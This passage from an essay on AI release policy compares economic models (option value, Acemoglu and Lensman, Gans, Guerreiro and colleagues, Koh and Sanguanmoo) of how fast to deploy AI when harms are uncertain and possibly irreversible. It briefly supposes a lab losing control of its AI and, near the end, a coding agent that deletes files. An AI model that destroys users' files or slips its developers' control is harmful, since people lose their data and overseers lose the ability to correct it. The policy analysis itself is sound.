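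A long stage can also create risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that develops increasingly powerful AI and might lose control of it. Gan distinguishes danger that accumulates every month from danger that comes with each gain in capability. Slowing down gives the monthly danger more time to accumulate and leaves the danger per gain unchanged. A restricted release has a similar drawback, since each extra month gives thieves more time to steal the AI.

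### Option value

Economists studied this kind of decision long before modern AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people can develop but never restore. If people expect to learn more about the value of leaving the land undeveloped, they have a reason to wait, and an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves that reason out.

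Suppose that clearing a forest for farming would earn 10 this year and 100 later. If the forest is kept, it will be worth 150 later if it contains useful medicinal plants and 20 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Someone who had to make a permanent choice today would clear it, because farming brings 110 and the forest is worth 85 on average. But if biologists can survey the plants this year, it is better to wait for the results, then keep the forest if it is worth 150 and otherwise clear it for 100. That plan is worth 125 on average, 15 more than clearing now.

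The survey adds 25 to the value of waiting, because without it someone who waited could expect at most the 100 from farming later. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher's concept measures this 25. It is never negative, but it can be smaller than the income lost by waiting. If farming earned 40 this year instead of 10, clearing the forest at once would be right even though nobody could undo it. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and treated irreversibility as a cost to weigh against the benefits.

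OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn more by waiting. The ability to withdraw access weakens the second condition. If a developer can end access instantly and the harm stops with it, releasing a model to everyone keeps the developer's options nearly as open as holding it back. The longer withdrawal takes, and the more damage remains afterwards, the closer a release comes to an irreversible decision such as clearing a forest.

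The third condition needs more care because people can learn either before development or through it. Biologists can survey a forest while it is still standing, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann point out that when development itself supplies the information, the case for doing some of it becomes stronger. How much to do depends on how quickly the information grows with the amount of development. If one well settles the question, there is no reason to drill more wells to answer it. Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether adoption itself supplies information and how quickly that information grows as adoption increases.

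### Why economic models give different advice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, regardless of how much they use the technology. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and its arrival would reveal that the technology is harmful. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without one makes people a little more confident that none is coming. When a disaster strikes, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. The yearly damage in each affected sector is between one and five times what the new technology produces there.

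A sector should then adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the yearly gain from using the new technology, with output Q_N, instead of the old one, with output Q_O. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the present value of being stuck with the harmful technology. In it, δ is the damage relative to the technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

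With these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its capabilities. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

These long delays depend heavily on η. If 5% of sectors were unable to switch back, instead of half, the same equation would give full adoption after about 15 and 24 years. If every sector could switch back, the right side would be zero and each should adopt the technology as soon as it is better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that sectors which can switch back do so immediately, so the withdrawal lag is zero. Their result is therefore a strong argument for caution with open weights or with systems that schools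 and hospitals can't easily replace, but a much weaker one for caution with a hosted model that people have just begun to use.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people learn whether AI is harmful by using it. In the two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the population using it, so giving it to 1% of people yields a 1% chance of discovering the harm.

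Suppose that the possible harm is ten times the benefit and has a probability of 10%, so the expected harm equals the benefit. Under Gans's equations, it is then best to give AI to everyone in the first period if people can stop using it in the second. If they can never stop, it is best to start with half of the population. When people can stop, a wide release can be worthwhile even if the expected harm is somewhat larger than the benefit, because they learn from it whether to continue. If they value second-period benefits 10% less, releasing AI to everyone is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 17%. The manuscript's formula gives 21%, but one of its signs doesn't match the payoffs that Gans derives it from.

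Gans calls learning that requires no adoption "lab learning". Some harms are easier to study this way than others. An experiment can show whether a chatbot helps students cheat on today's assignments, but not how teachers and students will change their behaviour over several years. Red teaming is a kind of lab learning. If it can find the important flaws before release, Gans's reason for releasing faster no longer applies.

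Gans's assumption about the 1% also makes small trials look almost useless. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the first few users provide much more information per person than later ones do. The chance that a test with m users reveals something is

(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users who would reveal it for certain and α is less than 1. If α is one-half and κ is 10 million, a test with 100,000 people succeeds 10% of the time and one with 2.5 million succeeds half of the time. A limited test is then the best policy whenever the expected harm from releasing the AI system exceeds the benefit. After the test, a regulator approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If the expected benefit is larger than the harm, the model recommends releasing to everyone immediately, since the developer can still withdraw the system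 before the second period.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of the limited test that their model predicts, but the match is imperfect. The test users in their model resemble the rest of the population and can't repair anything, while Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for the software they could fix. They also represent irreversible releases in a surprising way, by giving the second period no weight. Learning then has no value, so the regulator simply permits or forbids the release. But even if the first million users could never give up an AI system, the developer could still decide not to give it to the other 99 million, which is the choice that Arrow and Fisher's argument is about.

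Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a developer can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may spread by each date. The regulator sets the cap in response to new information, and the developer may stay below it without penalty. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what it wants. This also holds if people can develop defences while they wait, provided harms become no easier to prevent as the technology spreads.

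| Model | What reveals harm | Can people go back? | Recommended release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Half of sectors can't | Gradual, over decades |
| Gans, reversible case | Use, in proportion to its scale | Yes | Everyone at once, unless harm is too likely |
| Gans, irreversible case | Use, in proportion to its scale | No | Often only part of the population first |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use, with small tests especially informative | Yes | Limited test first if expected harm exceeds the benefit |
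| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and use | No | A cap that changes with the evidence |

None of these models settles how fast to release AI in general, because the right assumptions depend on the harm. A coding agent that deletes files fits Gans's reversible case fairly well, except that a small trial would probably reveal the problem. Damage from a published AI model that helps people make weapons is much closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's case, and waiting for real-world use to reveal the harm would be reckless.

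### When developers and society disagree about the risk

The comparison between phL and (1 − p)bT includes harm to everybody. A developer that earns the full benefit of a release but pays for only a tenth of the harm would stage the release only if h were more than about 630 times b, instead of 63 times. Acemoglu and Lensman, like Guerreiro and colleagues, conclude that companies adopt or release AI too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm.

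Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem if they and the regulator agreed about the risk, but they may not. A developer that put the chance of a flaw at 1% instead of 5% would stage only if h exceeded 330 times b, even if it expected to pay for every dollar of damage. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer would gain by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer compulsory tests followed by approval. The first version of their work, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), relied more on liability. It found that neither compulsory testing nor approval was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

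Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that a single tax rate can slow adoption everywhere but can't change which sectors adopt first. Social media companies might adopt a technology early because it is profitable for them, even if it spreads disinformation that harms everyone else. A regulator can correct the order by letting sectors where the technology could do little harm adopt it freely and making the others wait, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

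A regulator that sets an order or a limit still has to estimate the risk itself, and its estimate can be wrong too. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their model also doesn't account for a developer's ability to withdraw a product, because scale never falls in it. A regulator could, though, allow faster growth for a developer that had shown in drills that it could end access within an hour than for one that needed a week.
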